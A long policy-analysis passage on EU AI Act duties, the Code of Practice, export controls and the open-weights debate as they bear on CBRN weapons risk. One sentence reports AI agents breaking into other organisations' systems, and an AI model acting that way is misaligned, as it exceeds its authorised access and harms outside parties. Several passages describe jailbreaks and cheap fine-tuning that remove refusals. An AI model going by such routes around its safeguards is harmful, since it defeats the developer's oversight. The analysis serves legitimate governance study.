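The Act exempts providers of some open-source models from supplying technical documents to the AI Office and to companies that build on the models. Under Article 53(2), the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, and it does not cover the duties in Article 55. The EU therefore regulates open-source models with systemic risk, which ECCN 4E091 left out.

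An open-weight developer has to do most of its safety work before release, because it cannot supervise or recall copies afterwards. Protecting the weights from theft is pointless once anyone can download them. To publish a model that could help someone make a weapon, the developer must be able to show that the risk is acceptable even after other people have modified the model.

People who modify someone else's model mostly have no duties of their own under the Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that not every modification creates a new model with a new provider. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a person becomes the provider of a modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Someone who spends a few hundred euros removing a model's refusals would use far less than that.

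Enforcement is also harder against a developer outside Europe. If a Chinese company publishes the weights of a dangerous model and has no European office, customers or assets, the Commission may struggle to collect a fine, and people in Europe may already have downloaded them.

### Military and research uses

The Act does not apply to AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A defence ministry can therefore build a private system for studying nerve agents without following the Act. If a company sells the same model to the public, it must still follow the Act for the public version. The exclusion therefore covers few, if any, of the models that an amateur could use.

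The exclusions for research could matter more. The Act does not cover models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also generally leaves out research and testing before a model reaches the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. A university that shares a protein model with other laboratories might rely on the first exclusion, but this is less clear if anyone can download the model for any purpose.

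A commercial developer gains little from the Act's exclusion for work before release, because it must notify the Commission early and, by launch, have evidence that it can gather only during development. It also can't always avoid the Act by keeping a model in-house. The Commission treats a model as being on the market if the developer uses it for internal work essential to a product or service it sells to others.

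### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is short, so the Commission arranged for independent experts to write a Code of Practice, which they published in July 2025. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains that the Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the Act. A developer that does not follow the Code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance". Its Safety and Security chapter covers systemic risk.

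CSET describes the central process as a cycle. The developer identifies risks, analyses how likely and severe they are, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process. The developer must always assess four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over the model, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

The Code describes the CBRN risk as enabling attacks or accidents. This includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm they can do, wording that METR (2025) repeats in a template for developers. The description therefore covers both a model that helps an amateur make a known weapon and one that helps a specialist make a worse one. Unlike the American state laws, it sets no minimum number of casualties, although the Act's idea of systemic risk still implies large-scale harm.

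For each of the four risks, the developer must define "risk tiers", levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. The developer must also explain which tiers are unacceptable and why, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty about its tests and safeguards. It may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

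The Code's evaluation methods include question sets, red-teaming and "human uplift studies", which are trials like Active Site's. Developers choose which methods suit the risk, so they do not have to run a laboratory trial with novices. But they must try to bring out the model's abilities as fully as a realistic attacker could. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that this includes testing a model as part of a larger system, for example with access to software tools.

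Developers must also have qualified outsiders test the model for systemic risks. The Code exempts developers from this if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if they looked early for suitable evaluators and found none. After release, developers must give independent researchers enough free access to keep studying the model, including versions with fewer safeguards.

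Safeguards must withstand jailbreaks and fine-tuning, and must suit the way the developer releases the model. A filter on the company's server may be adequate for a closed model, but it has no effect when people download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

The developer must also say which attackers its security can stop, including criminals outside the company and disloyal staff, and must protect the model's weights until it publishes or deletes them. A model is exempt from these security commitments if a more capable model is already available to download. The Code bases this exemption directly on capabilities, whereas the similar exemption in ECCN 4E091 was based on training computation.

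Before launch, the developer sends the AI Office a Model Report explaining its tests, safeguards and reasons for going ahead. It can deliver the full report up to 15 working days late if it sends an interim version on time. It must report a death linked to the model within 10 days, and a serious security breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days. It also publishes summaries of its framework and Model Reports when those summaries are needed to assess or reduce the risk.

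### Who has signed

Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the Code's signatories. Elon Musk's xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so its partial signature does not weaken its commitments on CBRN weapons. Meta refused to sign, arguing in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it still has to comply with Article 55.

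Whether a developer has signed the Code is a poor guide to how its models behave. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) grades nine developers' models on public tests, including whether they give useful answers to dangerous CBRN questions. Anthropic scored 85.7, OpenAI 82.4 and Meta 37.5. Mistral, which signed the whole Code, came last with 9.4.

These scores do not show that Mistral has broken its commitments, because the tests measure what a model will answer, not how much its answers help a novice. A weak model that answers everything may be less dangerous than a strong one whose filters sometimes fail. But the scores do suggest that the AI Office should ask Mistral how it judged the risk acceptable for any of its models that has systemic risk.

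### One model from risk assessment to release

The AI Act would cover Cedar, the hypothetical French model that the American control list did not cover because its weights were public. Suppose Cedar's developer has signed the Code and has not yet released the model. Training Cedar takes 6 × 10^26 operations, 60 times the EU threshold, so the company notifies the Commission as soon as it plans the run.

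The company has to consider CBRN weapons whether or not it expects a problem. In one of its scenarios, a person without laboratory training uses Cedar for several months to grow a dangerous pathogen. The company decides that the risk becomes unacceptable if a novice using Cedar is three times as likely to complete a representative laboratory task as a novice using the internet.

The company tests this on a harmless substitute task with 120 novices. Of the 60 who use a version of Cedar without refusals, 24 succeed, compared with 12 of the other 60. The success rate with Cedar is twice as high, which is below the limit, but the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 3.6. Because the company cannot rule out a tripling, it applies its safety margin and treats the unacceptable tier as reached.

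The company then trains Cedar to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter that checks each conversation. Outside evaluators spend several weeks trying to bypass these safeguards on the company's servers and obtain little useful help, so the company concludes that it can offer Cedar through an API. But the evaluators also fine-tune a copy of the weights, and the refusals disappear within a day. The filter doesn't protect the copy either, because it runs separately from the model.

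The company therefore launches Cedar as a closed model and sends the AI Office its Model Report. It now has to protect the weights from theft and watch for misuse. It could still publish an open version later, perhaps one trained without the most dangerous biology data, but it would have to repeat the assessment.

A rival with identical test results might have set its limit at five times a novice's chance of success. Its confidence interval would then fall well below the limit, so it could publish the weights. The rival would have followed the same steps as the first company, but its compliance would depend on whether it could justify that limit to the AI Office.

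### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models that were already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission can now:

- demand documents and information from a developer;
- evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information is insufficient or it needs to investigate a systemic risk;
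- require a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model; and
- fine a developer.

Article 101 caps fines at 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million, far above the caps in the American state laws. The Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or giving misleading information. It must take the company's commitments under the Code into account when it sets the amount.

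The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted less than two weeks before enforcement began, sets out the procedure for evaluating models. Evaluators can ask for the model's weights and the same access as the developer's own employees. This would let them test a version of the model without its refusals, which matters most if someone might steal or publish the weights. Evaluators can also make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they are testing.

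The regulation allows emergency measures before formal proceedings begin, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission can take them if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act. Unlike the Commerce Department in June 2026, the Commission would not have to treat access to a model as an export, and its order could protect against misuse by users inside Europe as well as outside. But a company that had followed the Code carefully might be able to contest the alleged breach.

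The AI Office sent its first information requests in August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers, gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler reports that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55. According to Mondaq, one group of requests covered security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. The questions about testing and security are directly relevant to CBRN risk, though neither account mentions weapons.

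On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. By early December, the Commission did not appear to have fined a developer or restricted a model under these rules.

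The 2026 Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, does not seem to have changed the CBRN duties. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Omnibus delayed the rules on high-risk AI systems and banned systems that generate certain sexual material. The Commission's online edition of the Act marks the passages that the Omnibus changed, and there are no such marks in Articles 51, 52 and 101.

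### Should developers set their own limits?

Many critics object that the law lets the companies it regulates decide what counts as an unacceptable risk. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) argues that the Code requires measurable tiers and thresholds but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) also found that the Code does not link its four risks to specific model capabilities, so the researchers had to work out those links themselves before they could judge what existing tests covered.

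Supporters can reply that nobody yet knows the right limit. The laboratory evidence is thin, and a fixed limit written in 2025 might have relied on question sets that models have since mastered. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicts that the chapter will move companies towards safer practices by turning general duties into concrete ones. A developer also has to defend its limit to a regulator, which a purely voluntary policy would not require.

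That defence is useful only if the regulator can test it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began. It can draw on outside experts, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new scientific panel of 60. Employees can also report concerns anonymously through a tool described in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). Their reports could be valuable because staff may know that a company chose a convenient limit after seeing its results. A simple improvement would be for the AI Office to compare developers' CBRN limits and publish the range, without revealing how the tests work.

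### Small biology models

Training Birch, the invented model of protein and gene sequences, took 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the EU threshold. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, but only if the model is general-purpose, and Birch may not be. If it isn't, lowering the threshold would not bring it under the systemic-risk rules either.

*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) examines ESM3, a protein model from the American company EvolutionaryScale that was trained with about 10^24 operations. The paper finds the Act ambiguous about biological models but argues that ESM3 could qualify, partly because Recital 98 associates generality with large models trained by self-supervision on a lot of data. The Commission's guidelines suggest otherwise. Their rough test for a general-purpose model requires that it can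 generate language, or images or video from text, and a protein model does none of these. The guidelines are not binding, but a developer could reasonably rely on them.

This gap matters more for trained biologists, who can use a model like Birch without a chatbot, than for non-experts, who could do little with a new protein sequence. The danger from non-experts increases if a chatbot can run the biology model and explain the results, but the Code then gives the chatbot's developer a reason to test that combination.

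### The burden on developers

Testing for CBRN risk is expensive, and a developer may have to delay a launch while outside evaluators test the model. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, acknowledges that complying with the Act had been more burdensome than expected. This refers mainly to late standards for high-risk systems, not to the duties for the most capable models.

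Those duties fall on relatively few companies, and a company that can afford a training run of 10^25 operations can usually afford to test the model. The Code also allows simpler methods for smaller companies and lets developers reuse earlier work on similar models. The burden is heaviest for developers that want to publish their models' weights, because they cannot rely on filters or account bans to make the risk acceptable. Some may respond by keeping capable models closed, which would reduce the risk from amateurs but also deprive independent researchers and small companies of models they could run themselves.

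## Do European and multilateral export lists cover AI models?

No European or multilateral export list appears to include AI model weights. European governments require licences to export advanced chips, pathogens and some laboratory equipment, and they can stop an unlisted item from going to a weapons programme. BIS listed model weights in January 2025, but no other government seems to have done the same.

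### The EU's Dual-Use Regulation

The EU controls dual-use exports through Regulation 2021/821, the Dual-Use Regulation. Its Annex I is a common list of controlled items for all member states, though national authorities grant the licences. The Regulation covers software and technical information as well as goods. Emailing a file to someone outside the EU counts as an export, and so does making it available to them online.

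Suppose the developer of Cedar, the invented French model, keeps the weights private but sends a copy to a bank in Brazil. The developer has exported software, but Annex I does not seem to cover the weights, so it needs a licence only if the catch-all in Article 4 applies.

Under Article 4, a national authority can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that the item may be intended for a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or for a missile that could deliver one. An exporter that knows of such a use must report it to the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Like the American catch-all rules, Article 4 does not name radiological weapons.

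Member states can also require a licence when the exporter only has grounds for suspicion. The European Commission's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an information note on national measures, shows that 15 states and two of Belgium's regions have done this. France and Germany have not. If Cedar's developer only suspected that a foreign customer wanted to make a biological weapon, French law would not require a licence unless the authorities intervened. An American company with strong enough suspicions might already have "knowledge" under the EAR.

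Article 8 deals with technical assistance, which the Regulation defines broadly enough to include advice, training and passing on working knowledge electronically. Much of what a chatbot does for a beginner fits that definition. But the basic rule covers only assistance connected with items listed in Annex I, and only when the authorities have told the provider about a weapons use or the provider already knows of one. Seven member states, counting Belgium for its Flemish region, have extended the rule to unlisted items. The Netherlands prohibits technical assistance for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons outright.

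These rules apply to exports and to help given to people from outside the EU. They do not cover a novice in Lyon who uses a French model, so the AI Act's duties on developers matter more in that case.

### The exemption for public information

The notes to Annex I exempt technology and most software that is "in the public domain", meaning made available without restrictions on passing it on. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025), which replaced the whole list, also exempts "basic scientific research". Its note on nuclear technology includes the public-domain exemption, but its note on nuclear software does not.

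If the EU added an ordinary entry for model weights, these notes would therefore exclude open-weight models, as ECCN 4E091 did. As under the EAR, a ban on sharing the file might disqualify a model from the exemption. It is less clear whether the exemption also limits Article 4, because the notes describe what the list controls and Article 4 covers items not on the list.

### What the current list covers

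The current Annex I took effect on 20 November 2026. The additions described in National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026) are mostly chips and chipmaking equipment, and none is an AI model. The list already covered chips with a total processing performance of at least 6,000 units, well below the Nvidia H100's roughly 16,000. It now also covers data-centre chips with at least 1,600 units if their performance per square millimetre is high enough. An older entry for "neural computers" covers specialised hardware, not trained models.

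A model's answer could still contain controlled information, because Annex I covers technology "required" to develop or produce listed goods, including dangerous pathogens. As under the American rules, it is unclear who exports such an answer and how a company could recognise it in time.

The 2026 list also tightened the control on DNA and RNA synthesisers, which matters more directly for biological weapons. It now covers machines that build strands of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500, whatever their error rate. This would make little difference to novices, who are more likely to order DNA than to make it.

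### National lists and the United Kingdom

A member state could control exports of model weights without waiting for the rest of the EU. Article 9 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation lets it control unlisted items for reasons of public security, "including the prevention of acts of terrorism", or human rights. The terrorism ground would suit a rule about non-experts better than most export-control provisions, which are about states.

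Governments have used Article 9 to control a wide range of items. According to the European Commission's note, Germany controls certain fermenters of 10 litres or more if they are exported to Iran or North Korea. Lithuania bans exports of ball bearings, smartphones and many other goods through its road crossings with non-EU countries. Latvia lists software made for intelligence services to extract data secretly. None of the entries printed in the note names an AI model, though the note refers to some national lists without printing them.

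Under Article 10, a member state can require a licence for an item on another member state's national list. The authority then tells the exporter to apply for one (Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, *European Commission publishes compilation of national export control lists*). The July 2026 compilation contains lists from Spain, the Netherlands and Finland (Lester, 2026, *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists*). Finland's list covers high-performance chips and related computers and technology, while the Dutch list focuses on chipmaking equipment. Denmark had meanwhile withdrawn its national list in favour of the EU's (Lester, 2026, *Denmark adopts EU export control list and withdraws national control list*).

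The United Kingdom controls exports under its own Export Control Act 2002. It has a dual-use list that combines an inherited version of the EU list with a national schedule, and a separate catch-all control for weapons of mass destruction. The UK does not appear to have listed model weights. According to National Law Review's *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence* (2026), a reform in June 2026 made it easier to export many listed items to trusted countries but left the lists unchanged.

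### What the Commission has said about AI

In October 2023 the Commission named AI, advanced chips, quantum technology and biotechnology as the four technologies most likely to present "sensitive and immediate" security risks, and asked member states to assess those risks jointly with it. The Commission was concerned that sensitive technology would leak to other countries and strengthen their armed forces, not that amateurs would use it. Matthew Eitel of CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, wrote during the Biden administration that the Commission was finalising an assessment to decide whether to impose export controls. The Commission does not appear to have published the result, and no control on models followed.

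The Commission could not have added an entry for AI models to Annex I by itself, because changes to that list must reflect commitments that the member states have accepted under international export-control groups or treaties. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) records seven uses of the Commission's power to amend the annexes between September 2021 and December 2025. Six updated the list, and the other removed Russia from the EU's general export authorisations.

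### The groups that write the lists

Four informal groups of governments decide most of what the lists contain. Before the 2021 Regulation, EU controls came only from such groups, according to WTTL's *EU Compiling National Export Controls Lists*, a trade newsletter article. The groups' decisions are non-binding, so they take legal effect only where a government puts them into its own law. Each group works by consensus, so any member can block a change.

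| Group | What it covers | Russia | China | EU itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional arms and dual-use items | Member | Not a member | Not a member |
| Australia Group | Chemical and biological items | Not a member | Not a member | Member |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Nuclear items | Member | Member | Observer |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and drones | Member | Not a member | Not a member |

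None of the European or multilateral export lists appears to include an entry for AI models. The Australia Group has come closest to addressing the concern about amateurs and biology, but it did so through controls on laboratory goods, by agreeing to a lower threshold for DNA synthesisers. It also added a chemical weapons ingredient to its list. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists cover items such as reactors and enrichment equipment, with related software and technology. They could cover some information that a model produces, but they don't specifically mention models.

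A decision by one of these groups can spread widely. Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) notes that Norway, which is outside the EU, aligns its lists with the EU's. Adding an item to the EU's list, Annex I, would also automatically ban its export to Russia under EU sanctions, with some exceptions.

### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement, which began in 1996, replaced the Cold War committee that had coordinated Western restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc. Unlike that committee, it included Russia. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, many members were restricting exports to Russia while it could still veto changes to their common list.

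In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission referred to reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies in Wassenaar, which kept them off the EU list. It proposed that member states accept matching commitments outside the group's consensus decisions, after which the Commission could add the items. Member states accepted such commitments in May 2025 and April 2026. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* (2025) describes the first additions, which included quantum computers and very powerful chips, as a response to risks that the international groups could not agree on unanimously.

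The EU could add model weights to Annex I by the same method if all its members agreed, so Russia's veto no longer explains why the weights aren't listed there. The veto also doesn't explain why they are missing from the Australia Group's lists, since Russia has no vote in that group. A simpler explanation is that most governments have not decided they want to control model weights. The international groups still agree on other changes, most recently to raise the thresholds for industrial lasers and rechargeable batteries.

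### The 2013 control on intrusion software

In December 2013, Wassenaar's members added controls related to "intrusion software" because they were worried about companies selling hacking tools to governments that spied on journalists and dissidents. The definition covered software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections, and also to extract data, change data or make a program run someone else's instructions.

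The members listed the systems and software for creating, operating, delivering or communicating with intrusion software, along with the technology for developing it. They left out the intrusion software itself to spare people with infected computers, who might otherwise have become exporters by carrying a laptop abroad.

The EU adopted the controls in 2014. BIS proposed its own version in May 2015, and security researchers and companies strongly opposed it. To show that a program has a flaw, a researcher often has to write code that exploits it, then send that code to the program's maker, which may be in another country. The proposed rule could have required a licence for that exchange, and for sharing the details with a foreign colleague at the same company. Testers who break into networks with the owners' permission use many of the same tools as criminals. Hewlett-Packard withdrew from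 a hacking contest in Japan that year because of the legal uncertainty.

BIS did not put its proposal into effect, and the United States went back to Wassenaar to renegotiate the text. In 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. They also replaced the broad phrase about operating and communicating with intrusion software with "command and control", and exempted certain software that only provides authorised updates. BIS adopted its controls in 2021, with an exception for many legitimate uses. They took effect in 2022, more than eight years after the original decision.

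The difficulty came from defining the software by what it does, because attackers and defenders need it to do the same things. A control on models that "can help make a biological weapon" would have a similar problem. It could cover a vaccine researcher's model, or the test results that a safety team sends to a colleague abroad. An entry limited to models "specially designed" to help make weapons would miss the general chatbots that amateurs use. The 2017 exemptions suggest that a workable entry would have to exempt safety testing from the start. But those exemptions depended on long negotiations over fairly stable categories of software, and a leading AI model may be out of date within a year.

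### China's rules

China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in September 2024, also warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Its wording is very close to that of the 2023 American executive order. The second version, from September 2025, adds that terrorists or extremists could use models to gain knowledge about these weapons, which would weaken existing controls.

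Under the first version, developers should also exclude sensitive data on such weapons from training. That could help with open-weight models, because removing a model's refusals does not add knowledge that was left out of its training. But a model may be able to infer some of the missing information, and the framework is guidance without penalties of its own.

China's Export Control Law of 2020 also has a catch-all. A company must apply for a licence to export unlisted items if it knows, or should know, that someone may use them for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism. Because it also covers terrorism, this rule may be broader than Article 4 of the EU Regulation.

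China also restricts exports of some AI technology by name. In August 2020, while the United States was pressing TikTok's owner to sell the app, China's commerce ministry added personalised recommendation, speech synthesis and certain interactive AI technology to its list of restricted exports. Those entries are not about CBRN weapons and have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing model weights. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for preventing terrorists from misusing AI, but opposed using technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to hold back other countries' AI.

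### Why the United States needs partners

If the United States refuses to let an American developer send model weights to a bank in Warsaw, the bank can ask a French or Chinese developer instead. The January 2025 rule was meant to limit this by extending American jurisdiction to models trained abroad on American chips, but it would have had less effect on developers that used other chips, and none on anyone who published the weights. The chip controls have more support from other countries. The EU's thresholds now overlap with the American ones, and in 2024 BIS created a licence exception for countries that adopted equivalent controls on quantum and chipmaking technology.

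Congress anticipated this problem in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (section 4817 in the US Code), which covers emerging technologies. The section requires the State Department to propose that the relevant international groups control any technology identified under it. If a group has not controlled the technology within three years, officials may decide whether the American control is still justified.

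CEPA recalls that the Clinton administration loosened its encryption controls in 1996, after critics argued that they hurt American companies and left innocent users abroad less secure, with little evidence that they were working. Like encryption software then, open-weight models are easy to obtain from other countries.

While the most capable models are closed and mostly American, a unilateral control might still delay a foreign government or make developers protect their weights better against theft. That advantage lasts only until someone elsewhere publishes a model good enough for the same task, and a non-expert may not need the best model.

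The Australia Group would be the natural place to seek a common control, since it already deals with chemical and biological items and Russia, which is not a member, cannot block it. But China is not a member either, and many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The group's existing technology controls also exempt information in the public domain. Unless members dropped that exemption for models, a new control would still leave amateurs free to download open weights.

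## Should the law control weights, capabilities or something else?

Almost everyone in this dispute accepts that a developer cannot take back a model after publishing its weights, but they disagree about how the law should respond. Some want to control the weights. Others would regulate models by what they can do, or focus on the people who use them and the goods an attacker has to buy. An export control on weights does the least to stop non-experts, because most of them could get a model's help without exporting anything. Rules based on capability address the danger more directly, but they need better tests than anyone has now.

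### The case for controlling weights

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, gives an example of a developer losing all control of its published weights. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network with no central operator who could take the file down.

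People can get around the safeguards of closed models too, but their developers can respond, as Anthropic did with a new filter after the June 2026 order. NTIA found that the methods developers use to protect hosted models do not work reliably on downloaded ones.

A weights file is also a definite object, so officials can say which file a rule covers, who may hold a copy and how they must store it. Nobody could list all the dangerous answers a model might give. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compare the weights of the most advanced models to sensitive information about weapons of mass destruction, and want states to keep those weights from terrorists. Much of their advice on weights concerns theft and disloyal staff, so it would help most with models that developers already want to keep closed.

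The best argument for restricting publication is that publishing a dangerous model is a much harder mistake to correct than withholding a harmless one. A developer that withholds a model can still publish it a year later, but nobody can undo a release. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) calls this "irreversible proliferation". A government that is unsure about a model therefore has some reason to delay its release, but the delay is worthwhile only if someone uses the time to find out more about the model.

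### The case against controlling weights

The harm comes from what a model does, and a novice can use it through a chatbot account without having its weights.

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) calls the debate about publishing weights futile, because attackers can extract training data or copy a model's behaviour by studying its answers. This is a serious problem if the aim is to keep a capability from a well-funded company. According to Tech Policy Press, some American officials wanted to restrict Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged copying of this kind. But copying a leading model takes skill, money and a great many questions. An amateur would benefit only if someone else made the copy and published it, so "futile" seems too strong for the risk from non-experts.

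Restrictions would also limit beneficial uses of open models. NTIA notes that open weights let academics and non-profits study AI safety without building their own model, and let hospitals and banks use a model without sending confidential data to another company. Security teams have built defensive tools from open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments preserve a mix of open and closed models so that such tools spread widely.

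The argument about defence is more convincing for hacking than for biology. A company that finds a flaw in its software can sometimes release a fix the same day, but developing a vaccine takes much longer. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker, even if defenders have the better model.

American restrictions would not bind foreign developers either. According to an article in Lawfare, Chinese open-weight models had less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. In 2026, they had about 61% of usage among its top models. OpenRouter handles only part of the world's AI use, but its customers evidently find these models good enough for a lot of work.

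### How far behind are open models?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many tests into a single capability index. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The average gap on the index was 8 points, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated the lag at three months.

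Open models can lag further behind in particular fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about seven months for reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs. None of these figures measures how much a model helps someone build a weapon. The general index may also understate the lag if developers have tuned open models to do well on familiar public tests.

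Individual open-weight models can come very close to the frontier. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released one, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) reports that it ranked third on the Vals Index, a comparison of leading models, behind two Anthropic models.

If a closed model became able in January to guide a novice through making a weapon, an open one might therefore do the same by May, or by August if the lag in biology is like the one in cyber. A control on closed weights alone could delay access to an unsupervised model by months, but not years. Just Security similarly argues that export controls in general may gain time, but are unlikely to succeed once open-weight releases have spread the technology around the world. A few months would be useful if governments had planned how to use them, for example to check which companies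 sell DNA without screening orders.

### The 2024 consultation

The 2023 executive order told the Commerce Department to consult the public about open weights. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024 and received 332. Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models* and NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models* describe some of the main positions:

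- CNAS wanted BIS to plan controls on everything from chipmaking to weights, because free American models let Chinese laboratories skip training they could not do or afford. It also saw a case for spreading models slightly better than China's, to keep China dependent on them, while holding back the best.
- The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security wanted the government to prepare narrow controls on models with worrying biological capabilities and discuss them with the Australia Group. It did not ask for controls "today".
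- Anthony Barrett proposed staged release, in which a developer gives limited access first and publishes the weights only if no serious harm has emerged after enough time.
- Microsoft wanted developers to choose how to release their models, and asked the government to define open models in line with the EAR's exemption for published material.
- The Software & Information Industry Association warned that broad controls could limit innovation without measurably reducing risk.
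- EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models, argued that open weights let many more researchers work on safety. The software company Databricks thought the greatest risks would come from prohibiting them.
- G.S. Hans, a law professor at Cornell, expected a First Amendment challenge to almost any export control on weights.

These positions differed less than they appeared to in public debate. Johns Hopkins was among the most worried about biological risks, but it wanted only to have controls ready and accepted that some open models benefit public health.

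NTIA assessed "marginal" risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond what comes from closed models, other technology such as search engines, and open models that people can already download. This sensibly avoids blaming open models for risks that would exist anyway. But comparing each new model with earlier open models can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose ten open models are released, and each makes a novice 10% more likely to succeed than the one before. After the tenth, the novice is about 2.6 times as likely to succeed as before the first, even though no single release added much. NTIA warned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to release another.

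The agency considered restricting open weights, monitoring them while building the ability to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. In July 2024 it chose monitoring, concluding that the evidence was not sufficient to show that restrictions were warranted or to rule them out for the future. It advised the government to collect evidence, measure how quickly open models catch up with closed ones, and be ready to restrict access if the risk grew. Six months later, BIS listed only closed weights, which was consistent with this advice.

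NTIA admitted that evidence of danger might appear only after a developer had released the model. Monitoring can still work if officials can use closed models to predict what open ones will soon do. If open models lag closed ones by four months, officials would have that long to test a closed model, agree that it was dangerous and bring a restriction into force. By comparison, BIS took 18 months to delete a control-list entry that it had already promised not to enforce.

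### What has changed since 2024

NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with CBRN weapons than the internet did. That is no longer a safe assumption for written tasks, although the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit on its main measure. The case for restricting some open models is therefore stronger than in 2024, but still incomplete.

The government has not done much of the monitoring that NTIA recommended, at least not through its main review of new models. That review is voluntary, and the White House settled its details in August 2026. *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026) reports that it applies to closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities. Open models from American companies are exempt, according to both that article and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost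 ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026).

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because only a review before release can change what happens to an open model. Tech Policy Press attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, and says the campaign went too far. Nvidia and other companies had been fighting a different proposal, to restrict Chinese open models. According to Lawfare, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table", and Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations warned against broad restrictions on open models.

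Politicians have attempted such restrictions before. California's governor vetoed an earlier safety bill, SB 1047, after what Just Security calls an "intense backlash" against its inclusion of open models. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley would ban imports of Chinese AI models as well as exports of American ones to China. Unlike most controls in this field, an import ban would apply to the novice in Ohio. But he could still find a copy on a foreign website, and he is unlikely to obey the ban if he is already planning to poison people.

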